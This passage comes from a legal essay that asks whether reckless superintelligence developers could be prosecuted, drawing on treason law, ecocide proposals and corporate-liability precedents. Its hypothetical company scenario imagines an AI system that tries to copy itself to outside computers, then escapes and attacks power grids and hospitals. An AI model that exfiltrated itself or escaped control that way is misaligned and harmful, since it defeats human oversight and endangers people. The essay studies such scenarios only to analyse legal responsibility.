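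The treaty that Annas and colleagues proposed would have countries prohibit anyone from starting a pregnancy, or trying to, with a cloned or intentionally modified embryo. The prosecutor would not have to prove that the child had suffered or that humanity was in danger. Annas and colleagues wanted to shift the burden of proof, so that people who want to do something prohibited must first persuade legislators to change the law. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence follows the same logic.

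One of their arguments applies almost unchanged to AI. They wrote that no scientist or corporation has the "moral warrant" to redesign humans, any more than to design a lethal new virus, because everyone on the planet should have a say. If the developer's 10% estimate is right, the argument is stronger for superintelligence than it was for cloning.

The UN debated a treaty on cloning, but governments could not agree about cloning embryos for research, and in 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead. National laws achieved more. By 2020 more than 50 countries had laws or regulations against modifying the genes of future children, according to the *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020). China did not need an international crime to punish the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos.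 A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

### What would an AI draft forbid?

Possessing anthrax does not by itself prove a crime, because vaccine researchers need it too. The Harvard Sussex draft therefore borrows the definition in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which covers germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. A prosecutor can show that a stockpile is larger than anyone needs for a vaccine. Cloning is even easier to prove, because the only question is whether an embryo is a clone.

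Neither approach works for superintelligence. The developer's purposes are peaceful, and a system that might kill everyone might also design medicines. An inspector also cannot examine a superintelligence until somebody has built one, which is what the law is supposed to prevent. A draft law on AI therefore has to name a level of risk, a level of capability or a measurable proxy for them.

A law against building any system with more than, say, a 1% chance of killing most people would target the real problem. But the court would have to decide what the chance was, and Newport and Hinton would give it very different answers. If the law relied on the developer's own estimate, companies would hire people who think the risk is low.

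Capability is a little easier to test, but mostly after training, when the danger may already exist. This is a problem for any ban that depends on a definition of superintelligence, including the one Sanders and Casar propose.

Computing power is the best substitute because a company knows in advance how much it plans to use, and an inspector can check. Like the alcohol limit for drivers, a cap on computing power would sometimes catch people doing no harm, such as a team training an enormous weather model. Legislators would also have to keep lowering the cap as engineers learned to get the same results with less computing. Still, developers would know exactly what was forbidden before they started, as the legality principle requires.

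### Uncertain odds and enormous benefits

Nobody can measure the probability of human extinction from past cases, but McKinnon argues that people can often tell that an activity makes a disaster more likely without knowing by how much. She adopts the philosopher Henry Shue's test, which says that people should stop debating exact probabilities if the possible loss is massive, its likelihood is significant and preventing it would not be too burdensome.

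This seems right for greenhouse gases. Under Shue's test, a likelihood is significant when scientists understand well how the loss would come about and the conditions for it are building up. But McKinnon puts AI among dangers for which there is much less evidence or reliable theory. By the standard she adopts, the developer might escape conviction until someone could explain in detail how an uncontrolled AI would kill nearly everyone, an explanation Marcus finds missing.

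Campaigners could reasonably object that this rewards engineers for not understanding what they build. A legislature could drop the requirement to understand the mechanism, but it would then need another way to exclude far-fetched fears. One example, which McKinnon also lists, is the worry that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth.

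The benefits are at least as hard to judge as the odds. The ecocide panel included benefits in its definition because it didn't want to criminalise housing and transport links, which can also do severe and lasting damage to nature. In *A Tale of Two Definitions*, Gillett (2023), who had prosecuted cases before international courts, listed the word "wanton" among four elements of the definition that needed strengthening.

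The test could fail for AI because almost any gamble looks acceptable to a developer who is optimistic enough. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so a system that cured it would need 80 years to make up for the gamble's 800 million expected deaths. But if the developer expected superintelligence to end nearly all deaths from disease and old age, which come to roughly 55 million a year, the expected gain would exceed the expected loss in about fifteen years.

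The prosecutor has two good replies. First, the panel's text, read literally, compares the benefits with the damage itself, without discounting the damage for being unlikely, and few people would accept the end of humanity in exchange for any benefit. Second, the developer should count only the benefits of taking the risk now. If a slower, safer project would deliver the same cures ten years later, the benefit of rushing is the lives saved in those ten years. But that could still be several hundred million people, so this second reply gets weaker the longer a safe version would take.

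The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people, partly because it would also prevent all future human lives. McKinnon describes this argument but deliberately does not rely on it. She thinks international courts exist to protect people, so she bases her proposed crime on the insecurity and suffering of those who would live through a collapse.

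### Would a new crime cheapen the old ones?

People who associate international crimes with Auschwitz may not want the same courts to try someone who hoped that nobody would die. The philosopher Larry May offers a principled version of this worry. In his theory, an atrocity is a crime against humanity because the attackers choose their victims for belonging to a group, such as an ethnic or religious one. Endangering everybody doesn't fit this definition, because it doesn't single out a group. But May allows for possible exceptions, such as the bombing of Hiroshima.

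McKinnon calls this part of May's theory a weak link. She quotes the philosophers Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman, who argued that the Nazis harmed the humanity of their Jewish victims rather than "humanity itself". They think international courts should protect people from widespread violations of their basic rights, whether or not the victims belong to the same group. McKinnon also draws on Antony Duff's view of a criminal trial as a community calling one of its members to account for a wrong that concerns everyone, a description that fits risking extinction especially well.

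These are good reasons for letting an international court try such a case, but they don't prove that the term "crimes against humanity" would keep its force. Annas and colleagues show how easily such language becomes exaggerated. They raised the prospect of weapons of mass destruction and bioterrorism when discussing experiments on embryos, though the best-known result so far is the birth of twins. But they sensibly wrote in a footnote that creating the new crimes mattered more than widening the ICC's definition of crimes against humanity. The ecocide panel also made its crime a separate one. A law on reckless AI development could likewise create a separate offence, named for the conduct it punishes.

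McKinnon's own doubts are more practical. She admits that a new crime might make international criminal law "even more fragile" and lead rich and powerful people to hide what they are doing.

### Where the ecocide amendment stands

Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed adding ecocide to the Rome Statute on September 9, 2024, according to the ICCBA, an association of lawyers who practise before the ICC. More than two years later it is still only a proposal, according to *Can Lawful Military Operations Constitute Ecocide?* (Bogensberger, 2026). But in The Brussels Times' *Campaign for recognition of ecocide enters new phase at international court*, the head of the campaign said progress had moved "at rocket speed".

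By the standards of the ICC, she may be right. The ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2024) lists proposals from seven countries. One of them, Mexico's proposal to make using nuclear weapons a war crime, dates from 2009. If the members cannot agree on an amendment unanimously, two-thirds of them must vote for it. Even then, the court could not prosecute the new crime if it was committed by citizens, or on the territory, of a member that had not accepted the amendment.

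The ICC also has more urgent problems. According to Justice in Conflict's *ICC member states must reject US terms to weaken the Court's jurisdiction* (2026), its members appear to be preparing to change the Rome Statute to satisfy the US government. Environmental lawyers have opened a second route by proposing to add "environmental destruction" to the planned treaty on crimes against humanity. In *Criminalising Catastrophe*, Mehta (2026) approves of the aim but expects problems because that treaty copies its structure from the Rome Statute. A similar clause on AI would face the same problems.

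National parliaments have moved faster. Mauritius made ecocide a crime in April 2026, according to Stop Ecocide International's *Where Ecocide Law Is Happening*. Belgium's law came into force on September 1, and two weeks later the Croatian government sent a bill to parliament, according to the same group's *Breaking News*. But these steps came more than fifty years after the Swedish prime minister Olof Palme raised the idea of making ecocide an international crime, in 1972. Campaigners who expect an AI catastrophe within ten years cannot wait that long, and would do better to begin with the countries where the companies work.

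## How would the analogy to treason work?

Treason is a crime against a particular state, so calling AI developers traitors to humanity is an analogy. The best way to test it is to take a precise legal definition of treason and replace its elements, one at a time, with their counterparts in the AI case. American law is a good source for the definition because it defines treason unusually strictly and most of the leading AI companies are American.

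### Treason in American law

The US Constitution limits treason to levying war against the United States or "adhering" to its enemies by giving them "Aid and Comfort". A conviction requires either a confession in open court or two witnesses to the same overt act, meaning something the defendant visibly did. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2381, the defendant must also owe allegiance to the United States. The penalty is death, or at least five years in prison and a fine of at least $10,000, and anyone convicted can never hold federal office.

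In *Cramer v. United States* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a treason conviction for the first time. Anthony Cramer was a German-born American who worked in a New York boiler room. In June 1942 he met an old friend, Werner Thiel, whom a German submarine had just landed to sabotage American industry. Cramer suspected that Thiel had come by submarine, but he still drank with Thiel and a second saboteur and looked after about $3,600 for Thiel. FBI agents were watching, and a jury convicted Cramer.

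The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction. The prosecutors had withdrawn the charge about the money because they could not prove it in the required way, leaving only the charge about the drinks. Two agents had seen the men talking, but nobody could show that the conversation had helped Germany. Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote the opinion, remarked that the saboteurs had not crossed the Atlantic "to tipple and trifle". Nine days after the decision, President Truman appointed Jackson chief American prosecutor for what became the Nuremberg trial.

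Jackson's opinion divides this kind of treason into two parts. The defendant must help the enemy and also adhere to the enemy, which means intending to betray the country. A citizen who sympathises with the enemy but does nothing is not a traitor. Nor is one who helps the enemy by profiteering or by striking in a weapons factory, but doesn't want the country to lose.

Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a life sentence for Hans Max Haupt, whose son Herbert was another of the saboteurs. Haupt had sheltered Herbert for six days, helped him buy a car, and helped him look for work at a factory that made parts for a military bombsight. Unlike drinks in a bar, this help was plainly useful to a saboteur. But the trial judge had told the jurors to acquit if Haupt meant only to help his son "as an individual" and not to injure the United States. The jurors didn't believe that was all he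 meant to do, perhaps because he had once said he would kill his son before sending him to fight Germany.

### Why the framers made the crime so narrow

Nearly all the men who drafted the Constitution in 1787 were traitors under British law, because they had fought their king. They also knew how loosely governments could use the charge. An English statute of 1351 made it treason to "compass or imagine" the king's death, and judges had stretched those words to cover people who had only written or spoken against him. During the American Revolution, supporting either the king or the state was treason against the other, and some of the new states made it treason just to express certain opinions.

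According to Jackson, the framers feared that a government might use the charge to crush peaceful opponents, and that an angry jury might convict an innocent person on perjured or flimsy evidence. Benjamin Franklin supported the two-witness rule because treason prosecutions were "generally virulent". James Madison thought the definition too narrow and wanted to leave Congress some freedom to widen it. The convention gave Congress none, and neither Congress nor the courts can create new treasons against the United States.

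Presidents have often softened the sentences too, and the United States has never executed anyone whom a federal court convicted of treason.

### Swapping in humanity and the machine

A campaigner could argue that every person belongs to humanity, depends on it and owes it loyalty. An AI that set out to kill or rule people would be humanity's enemy. On this argument, a person who creates such an AI betrays humanity, because creating it would help the enemy more than any traitor has ever helped a foreign army.

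The last column applies each part to the developer who accepts a 10% risk of disaster.

| Part of the crime | American treason | Treason to humanity | Does the developer fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegiance | Owed to the United States | Owed to humanity | Disputed |
| Enemy | A foreign power at war with the country | A hostile AI | Not when the developer acts |
| Aid and comfort | An act that really helps the enemy | Building the AI | Yes, if the AI turns hostile |
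| Intent | To betray the country | To betray humanity | No |
| Proof | Two witnesses to the same overt act | The same | Yes |

The act would be easy to prove, since hundreds of engineers could testify that the head of the company ordered them to train the system. Proving that it aided an enemy would not be much harder. Jackson borrowed a British judge's definition of aid as any act that strengthens an enemy or tends to, and creating the enemy would meet that definition.

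### Do people owe allegiance to humanity?

Courts have sometimes interpreted allegiance broadly. In January 1946 the British hanged William Joyce, who had broadcast Nazi propaganda from Germany, although he was born in New York and was never a British subject. He had lied to get a British passport, and the judges held that he owed allegiance for as long as it entitled him to British protection. Tomoya Kawakita, a dual American and Japanese citizen, abused American prisoners of war while working in Japan. The US Supreme Court decided by four votes to three that a dual citizen abroad still owed the United States certain duties in wartime unless he had very clearly renounced his citizenship, according to Oxford University Press' *Kawakita v. United States*. President Eisenhower commuted Kawakita's death sentence, and President Kennedy later paroled him and deported him to Japan.

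In both cases the accused owed loyalty to a government that offered protection in return, and could have ended the relationship. Humanity has no government to protect people or issue passports, and nobody can renounce membership in humanity. A court trying someone for disloyalty to humanity would also have to decide what loyalty required, and people disagree about whether building AI will save humanity or ruin it.

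Some philosophers make the idea sound less strange. George Fletcher argued in his 1993 book *Loyalty* that loyalty always involves a third party, a rival who might tempt a person away. Humanity as a whole has never had such a rival, and a superintelligence could be the first. Bernard Williams imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without humans. He thought the right response to a human who agreed with them would be to ask which side that person was on.

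Avishai Margalit would disagree, because he argued in *On Betrayal* (2017) that people can betray only those with whom they have a "thick" relationship, such as family, friends or a community with a shared past. On this view, strangers who share only their humanity can wrong one another terribly but can't betray one another. Williams's question seems the better guide if there are two sides, because a person who helped the aliens would surely be betraying somebody. But the developer in the example has not joined the other side and hopes there won't be one.

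OpenAI's 2018 charter stated that its primary "fiduciary duty" was to humanity. A fiduciary duty is the legal duty of loyalty that a trustee has towards the people whose property the trustee manages. Campaigners can argue that OpenAI's leaders volunteered for this duty, which is a better argument than saying they owe humanity loyalty because they are human. However, a statement of principles is unlikely to create a duty that humanity could enforce in court, and the charter doesn't apply to leaders of other companies.

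### An enemy that nobody has built

In American treason law, an enemy is a foreign power in open hostilities with the United States. Thiel and Herbert Haupt were working for such a power when Cramer and Hans Haupt met them. When the developer orders a new system, there is no hostile AI to adhere to, and the developer estimates that there probably never will be.

The campaigner could switch to the other branch of treason, levying war, because a person who raises a rebel army doesn't need an existing enemy. But in 1807, in a case against two associates of the former vice-president Aaron Burr, the Supreme Court held that people must actually have assembled to carry out a treasonable purpose by force, and that plotting and recruiting are not enough. Even if a court counted software as an army, the developer would not have a treasonable purpose.

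The analogy works much better once a hostile AI exists. Suppose a system has escaped from its company and begun to attack people, and an engineer who knows this gives it a data centre to run on, some money and a password to another company's network. Haupt gave similar help when he provided a bed, a car and a job. If the engineer wants the AI to win, every part of the analogy except allegiance fits well. If the engineer helps only out of pity, a jury following the instruction in Haupt's case would have to acquit, because the aim was to help the AI as an individual and not to injure humanity. This defence may prove realistic, since some people already worry about the welfare of AI systems.

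### Is a gamble a betrayal?

Jackson wrote that aid to the enemy must be intentional, not "merely negligent or undesigned", and that the defendant must also "intend to betray his country by means of the act". The developer in the example intends to build the system but not to betray anyone by building it.

Jurors can't read minds, so Jackson allowed them to assume that people intend the natural consequences of their actions, meaning those that a person with the defendant's knowledge would reasonably expect. If internal documents showed that an executive put the chance of disaster at 90% and went ahead, jurors might reject any claim of innocent intentions. They would have no such basis for rejecting it if the estimate were 10%, because the expected result would be that people survive. A developer racing rivals for money looks more like Jackson's profiteer, whose greed weakens the country but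 does not make him a traitor.

In everyday speech, betrayal is broader than treason. A trustee who bets a widow's savings on a horse has betrayed her, even if he hoped to double them for her. So a campaigner can reasonably say that a developer of dangerous AI has betrayed people by gambling with something that was not the developer's to risk. But this supports punishing the developer for breach of trust, a much less serious crime than treason.

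Some reckless or negligent failures carry severe penalties. Under American military law, a court-martial can sentence a sentry to death for sleeping on duty in wartime, even if the sentry did not mean to help the enemy. This offence has its own name and definition, and it applies to soldiers ordered to stay awake. It suggests that campaigners could demand a heavy sentence for recklessness without treating it as treason.

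The analogy fits a developer who wants machines to replace humanity and builds them for that purpose. Some people in AI openly welcome that outcome. By Jackson's standard, holding or publishing that opinion is not treason, because treason requires aid as well as sympathy.

### Betraying a country

A developer could also commit ordinary treason, for example by giving an American company's technology to an enemy of the United States. Prosecutors would need no analogy in that case, but they would have to show that the recipient was an enemy, and the United States is not at war with China. Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who were executed after a trial over atomic secrets, were convicted of conspiring to commit espionage rather than treason because the Soviet Union had been an American ally. Prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer accused of taking AI secrets to benefit Chinese companies,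 with economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

*Trump Claims His Administration Threatened to Jail AI Executive* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that the United States had accused a woman of spying for the Chinese government to gather information about Nvidia's most advanced hardware. China denies the allegation. Even if true, it describes espionage, not treason. If the two countries were at war, an American who deliberately passed on the same secrets to help China win could be a traitor, but a company that lost them through poor security would still only be negligent.

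Calling a leak treason assumes that superintelligence is something the country should want and keep for itself. Miller, who called developers traitors to both the nation and the species, thinks nobody should build it. Loyalty to the nation and loyalty to the species can also conflict. Theodore Hall, a young physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, later said he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb. The philosopher Cécile Fabre argues that treason is sometimes morally justified, for instance when the traitor's country is fighting an unjust war. A researcher who told foreign governments about a secret and extremely dangerous AI project might likewise betray their country out of loyalty to humanity.

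### Enemies of all humanity

Lawyers have long called pirates *hostes humani generis*, or enemies of all humanity, a label that does not depend on allegiance to any country. Any country that caught a pirate could try him. William Blackstone, the English jurist whom the American framers read closely, wrote that a pirate had declared war on all mankind.

An American appeals court extended the idea in 1980. A Paraguayan police officer had tortured 17-year-old Joelito Filártiga to death, and his family found the officer living in Brooklyn. The judges let the family sue him there and described torturers as enemies of all mankind, like pirates and slave traders before them. The case was civil, so it did not establish that any country could imprison him.

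This label would suit campaigners better than "traitor" because they would not have to prove that the developer owed loyalty to humanity or had helped a separate enemy. The developer would be the enemy. But the problem of intent remains, because pirates and torturers harm people on purpose and a reckless developer doesn't.

The reason any country could try pirates is also disputed. When Israel tried Adolf Eichmann in 1961, its judges compared his crimes to piracy. Hannah Arendt objected that countries had claimed the power to try pirates because piracy happened on the high seas, where no country's criminal law applied. On that view, the comparison to piracy is a poor fit for an executive working in California. Still, a machine that might kill everyone gives every country a stake in the case, which is a stronger reason for shared jurisdiction than most piracy gave.

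The phrase is dangerous because people may feel entitled to kill anyone described as everybody's enemy. The legal philosopher David Luban acknowledged this in a 2018 essay and defended the phrase only if it leads to a fair trial. Using the phrase also doesn't require a death sentence. American law once punished piracy with death and now punishes it with life in prison.

### What the word "traitor" adds

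If the developer's system killed millions of people, a prosecutor could already seek a conviction for manslaughter. Calling the developer a traitor adds the accusation of betraying one's own side, which people have long regarded as worse than ordinary killing. Dante put traitors at the bottom of hell, below murderers. England hanged murderers, but for centuries it hanged, disembowelled and quartered men convicted of high treason.

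American law also classes treason, along with rebellion and seditious conspiracy, as an offence against the state. The Supreme Court left this category out when it restricted the death penalty for other crimes. A new crime of treason to humanity would not automatically belong in this category, because humanity is not a state.

But disloyalty seems a poor description of what the developer has done wrong. A visitor from Mars who built the same machine and took the same 10% risk with human lives could not betray humanity, because the visitor would owe it no allegiance. People would still have just as much reason to stop the visitor and to be furious. The wrong is the risk to eight billion people, and a prosecutor can condemn that without proving disloyalty.

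The related crime of concealing treason could be a more useful model for campaigners. Under section 2382 of the U.S. Code, a person who owes allegiance to the United States and knows of a treason can go to prison for up to seven years for concealing it instead of promptly reporting it. A similar law could require AI staff to report a forbidden project to the authorities, and legislators could pass it without calling anyone a traitor.

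### Who decides who is a traitor?

Whoever controls the prosecutors can decide whom to call a traitor, and American politics in late 2026 shows why this should worry campaigners. On September 14, six days after Coxon's warning, President Donald Trump posted that AI "destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX". Altoona Mirror's *Trump calls data center concerns a ‘conspiracy’* (2026) reports that he was responding to calls from several technology leaders, including Amodei, for greater government oversight.

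Raw Story's *'Traitors beware'* (2026) quotes the rest of Trump's statement. He described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and ended, "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers, BEWARE!" He did not say which people he meant, but he was evidently targeting opponents of AI. Because he included leakers, he might also regard the whistleblowers whom Miller would welcome back as traitors.

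Two days later, the Justice Department warned that anyone who took part in public activities, including demonstrations, as an agent of a foreign power had to register or face up to five years in prison. Hampton (2026), in *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison*, noted that the warning named nobody and did not mention AI, and that the department promised to respect free speech. The journalist Ken Klippenstein nevertheless linked the warning to Trump's posts and argued that ordinary Americans were the real targets.

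The evidence for a Chinese plot was thin. A Gallup survey had found that 71% of Americans, including 63% of Republicans, opposed a data centre in their area, and China is unlikely to have recruited so many people. Kevin O'Leary, an investor who had claimed that China was paying protesters against his planned data centre, later conceded that he had "no evidence".

According to Raw Story's *'What has happened to you?'* (2026), Trump announced in October that the White House would consider anyone who used the term "Artificial Intelligence" an "enemy". He preferred "super intelligence". Nobody is likely to be tried for using the term, but the episode shows why courts cannot let a president decide who counts as an enemy.

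Trump also claims to have threatened someone on the other side of the argument. In a *60 Minutes* interview that CBS broadcast on November 8, he recalled that "somebody was reported to us to be doing something bad with AI" and said his administration had told this person, a leader at "one of the big" AI companies, to "get ready to go to jail". Yildirim reported that Trump didn't think the executive had acted maliciously and that the executive then "totally changed everything". Trump had accused Amodei by name in September of doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, but it is unclear whether both remarks concern the same incident.

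Nobody has confirmed the story. Trump did not name the executive, describe the conduct or say when the call took place, and the interview identified no investigation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says Jail Warning Changed Unnamed AI Company Leader's Behavior* (2026). If the story is true, a government frightened an executive into changing course without telling the public which law the executive had broken. Some campaigners might like the result, but a government could use the same method just as effectively against them.

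Defenders of a treason-like crime can reply that posts and phone calls are not convictions, and that strict definitions let courts resist pressure to convict. In 1851, Black residents of Christiana, Pennsylvania, fought off and killed a slaveholder who had come to recapture people who had escaped slavery. Federal prosecutors charged about forty people with treason, arguing that resisting the Fugitive Slave Act amounted to levying war. They first tried Castner Hanway, a white miller who had refused to help the slaveholder. The judge told the jurors that the facts did not amount to treason, and they acquitted Hanway in about fifteen minutes. The Supreme Court also overturned Cramer's treason conviction while the country was still at war with Germany.

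Courts have also failed in treason cases. Virginia hanged John Brown in 1859 for treason against the state, among other crimes, after he tried to start a slave revolt there, although he had never lived in Virginia and his lawyers argued that he owed it no allegiance. In 1949 a federal jury convicted Iva Toguri D'Aquino, an American whom the press called "Tokyo Rose", of treason for broadcasting from Japan during the war. The rule requiring two witnesses did not protect her, because the two main witnesses lied under pressure from the authorities, as they later admitted. President Ford pardoned her in 1977.

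A treason-like crime for AI developers could also be abused. To convict the developer in the example, legislators would have to drop the requirement of intent to betray, accept an enemy that does not yet exist and base allegiance on being human. This would remove the limits that make the American definition of treason hard to abuse. A president could then argue that campaigners who slow down AI are the traitors to humanity, because they are recklessly helping China to build a hostile AI first.

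A ban on training certain systems would be much harder to turn against critics, because a hostile government could not use it to convict a protester who had never trained a model. The government could still enforce the ban selectively, by prosecuting only the companies it disliked.

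## Who inside a company would be guilty?

Thousands of people help build an advanced AI system, and a court could convict each of them only for what that person did and knew. After a disaster, the chief executive would be in real danger of a manslaughter conviction, and whoever led the research might be too. Most of the staff, the investors and the officials would probably go free.

A hypothetical company with 3,000 employees shows why. Its chief executive believes the next system has a 10% chance of killing most of humanity, and orders the staff to build it. A research lead who shares that estimate designs the training. A junior engineer, who has heard the public warnings but seen no internal reports, keeps the computers running.

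A safety researcher finds that the system has tried to copy itself to outside computers and recommends a delay. The executive refuses, so the researcher spends a month training the behaviour away and then honestly reports that it seems to have stopped. An investor who has put in $5 billion sits on the board. A government official who could forbid the project reads the safety report and approves it. The system later escapes and attacks power grids and hospitals in several countries, and two million people die.

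| Person | Knowledge | Power to stop the project | Causal contribution | Risk of a manslaughter conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Believed in the 10% risk and knew about the copying | Could cancel it | Ordered it | High |
| Research lead | The same | Could refuse, and so delay it | Designed the training | Substantial |
| Junior engineer | Public warnings only | None | Tiny | Very low |
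| Safety researcher | Discovered the copying | Could only advise | Made the system safer, but also easier to release | Low |
| Investor | Public warnings and board papers | One vote on the board | Paid for the computers | Low |
| Official | The safety report | Could forbid it | Approved it | Low, unless the official ignored clear danger signs |

### Who caused the deaths?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for harm done by a machine whose behaviour its maker could not predict or control. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, applies the idea to AI systems that act on their own, and *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) warns that it is becoming harder to trace blame back to a user, owner or programmer. The gap is a serious problem when a machine does something nobody imagined. But the chief executive did foresee that the system might kill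 people, even without knowing how, and is responsible in the same way as someone who lets a tiger loose in a town without knowing whom it will bite.

Krook mainly worries about AI systems that hire people online to do physical jobs without telling them what the jobs are for. An escaped system could do this too. Workers who knew nothing would be innocent, and a prosecutor would pursue whoever set events in motion instead. A criminal who knowingly took control of the system would be different, because courts often treat another person's free and deliberate choice as breaking the chain of causation.

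The number of contributors creates a separate difficulty, which Krook calls the problem of "many hands". The junior engineer can say that someone else would have done the job and the same two million people would have died, but every member of a firing squad can say the same. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. Criminal courts don't usually acquit accomplices for being replaceable. A better defence is that the engineer knew too little about the danger.

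In practice, prosecutors may blame whoever was closest to the machine. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide to criminal liability for AI companies, prosecutors found "no basis" for charging Uber. They charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television show and eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. At the imagined company, the equivalent might be an engineer who was supposed to be watching the system on the night it escaped.

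### Helping and paying

To convict the others as accomplices, a prosecutor must first prove that somebody committed a crime. Suppose the chief executive is guilty of manslaughter. The *General Principles of Criminal Law* in the Rome Statute require a person who aids a crime to do so "for the purpose of facilitating" it. A person can hardly intend to facilitate an accident, so if the ICC could try the case, almost nobody who helped the executive would meet this test.

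Some courts require only that the helper knew about the crime. That was the test for Tesch, who sold the gas, and in 2021 France's highest court adopted a similar test for complicity in crimes against humanity. That case concerned Lafarge, a cement company that paid nearly €5.6 million to Islamic State and two other armed groups to keep a factory running in Syria. Investigators are still considering the complicity charge, but in April 2026 a Paris court convicted the company and several former executives of financing terrorism, according to *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026).

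The chief executive, Bruno Lafont, got six years in prison for approving the payments, and the deputy who led the negotiations got five. A manager of the Syrian subsidiary got three years, two of them suspended. The defendants argued that the armed groups extorted the money and that the factory stayed open for its employees' sake. The court replied that Lafarge had "full decision-making autonomy" and could have closed the factory. Lawyers for Lafont and the deputy said they would appeal. An AI executive who blamed the race to build AI would get a similar answer, but he would have taken a risk, whereas Lafont knew he was paying terrorists.

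A Swedish case may be more relevant to people who take chances. Ian Lundin and Alexandre Schneiter, who led a Swedish oil company, are accused of aiding war crimes in Sudan. Prosecutors say they asked the Sudanese government to secure an oilfield although they understood that its forces would fight illegally, or at least didn't care whether they would. Johansson (2026) reported in *Advokaterna om uppskjuten dom* that the defence expects a complete acquittal. In *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan* (2026), Stockholms tingsrätt postponed the verdict from December 3, 2026 to February 17, 2027. Even if the judges accept that indifference is enough for guilt, that standard would not cover an AI executive who hopes that everyone will live, because that executive is not indifferent.

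The Model Penal Code's rule on accomplices suits reckless projects better, because a helper must intend to assist the dangerous conduct but need only be reckless about the deaths. The research lead wanted the training to succeed and knew about the 10% risk, so this rule could make the lead an accomplice to manslaughter. It could also apply to hundreds of senior engineers who had read the internal reports, and a prosecutor would have to decide which of them to charge.

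American prosecutors have a harder task when a customer commits the crime. Just Security compares two cases. Managers of Backpage, a classified advertising website, edited prostitution advertisements to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own rules. Two pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three more. FedEx allegedly kept delivering drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it treated the pharmacies like any other customer. The government dropped the case four days into the trial. A Justice Department official said in August 2025 that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". The official was discussing cryptocurrency, but the same reasoning could help the junior engineer's defense.

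Victims cannot easily sue instead. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), people who said that China had persecuted them for their religion sued Cisco and two executives for building the surveillance technology that helped catch them. The court held that neither of the two human-rights statutes they relied on allows suits for aiding and abetting. It therefore didn't need to decide whether aiding and abetting requires purpose or only knowledge, one of the questions listed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Cisco Systems Inc v Doe*. The ruling does not limit criminal prosecutions.

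The closest precedents for the investor come from two other Nuremberg trials. In 1947 American judges convicted the industrialist Friedrich Flick partly because he had knowingly given money to the SS. But in 1949 another American court acquitted the banker Karl Rasche of charges over loans to SS businesses that used slave labour, reasoning that a bank sells credit much as a merchant sells goods. The investor in the imagined company is more like Rasche, and the company, unlike the SS, is not a criminal organisation. An investor who used the board seat to overrule the safety researcher would have done more than supply money, and would be more likely to be convicted.

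### Groups and bosses

Under the Rome Statute's broader rule for groups with a "common purpose", anyone who intentionally contributes to a group's crime in any way can be guilty if they know that the group intends to commit it. In 2014 the ICC convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, on this basis for helping to supply weapons for a massacre. The imagined company's common purpose is to build a product, so the rule does not apply. But if its leaders secretly wanted machines to replace humanity, an engineer who found out and kept working could be guilty, even if they hoped the plan would fail.

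Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes bosses responsible for crimes by people under their effective control. A civilian boss must have known about the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them, and must have failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or report them. This test is more lenient than the one for military commanders, but courts have applied similar rules to company bosses. In 2000 the UN tribunal for Rwanda held Alfred Musema, the director of a tea factory, responsible for employees who took part in the genocide.

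The safety researcher's report of attempted copying is the sort of information that Article 28 describes. But the executive's human subordinates did not commit a massacre, and an AI is not a subordinate in the legal sense because it cannot commit a crime. Governments could extend the rule to AI systems under a person's control. It would then fit the chief executive well and perhaps the research lead, but not the investor or the official, who do not run the company day to day.

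In a few industries, American law has a harsher rule for bosses called the responsible corporate officer doctrine. It comes from the Supreme Court's *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), which concerned Joseph Dotterweich, the president of a company that had shipped mislabelled and adulterated drugs. Nobody proved that he knew about the shipments. The majority held that he could be guilty because he had a "responsible share" in them, but thought it "too treacherous" to define which employees this covered. Justice Frank Murphy objected in dissent that "guilt is personal".

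The U.S. Supreme Court clarified the test in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park ran a grocery chain with 36,000 employees, and inspectors had found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. Park said he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates". The court held that an officer is guilty if he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so, though he can argue that he was powerless. Park was fined $50 on each of five counts.

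Jack and Peter DeCoster, who ran an Iowa egg company, went to prison under the same doctrine. Officials estimated that their eggs had infected about 56,000 people with salmonella. Inspectors found manure piled to the rafters in one building, and employees had bribed an official. The DeCosters said they had not known the eggs were contaminated, and no evidence showed that they had. The Eighth Circuit upheld their three-month sentences in *United States of America v. Austin DeCoster* (2016), explaining that they were being punished for their own neglect, not for their employees' acts.

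The doctrine would cover the chief executive, who had the authority to stop the project, and possibly the research lead, but not the junior engineer, who had no such power. It works only where legislators have created an offence that doesn't require awareness of wrongdoing, as Krook proposes for AI developers. It also limits punishment. The judges in the DeCosters' case accepted a conviction without proof of a guilty mind partly because the penalty was "relatively small", at most a year in prison, so a prosecutor who wants a long sentence has to prove much more.

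### Do the warnings prove recklessness?

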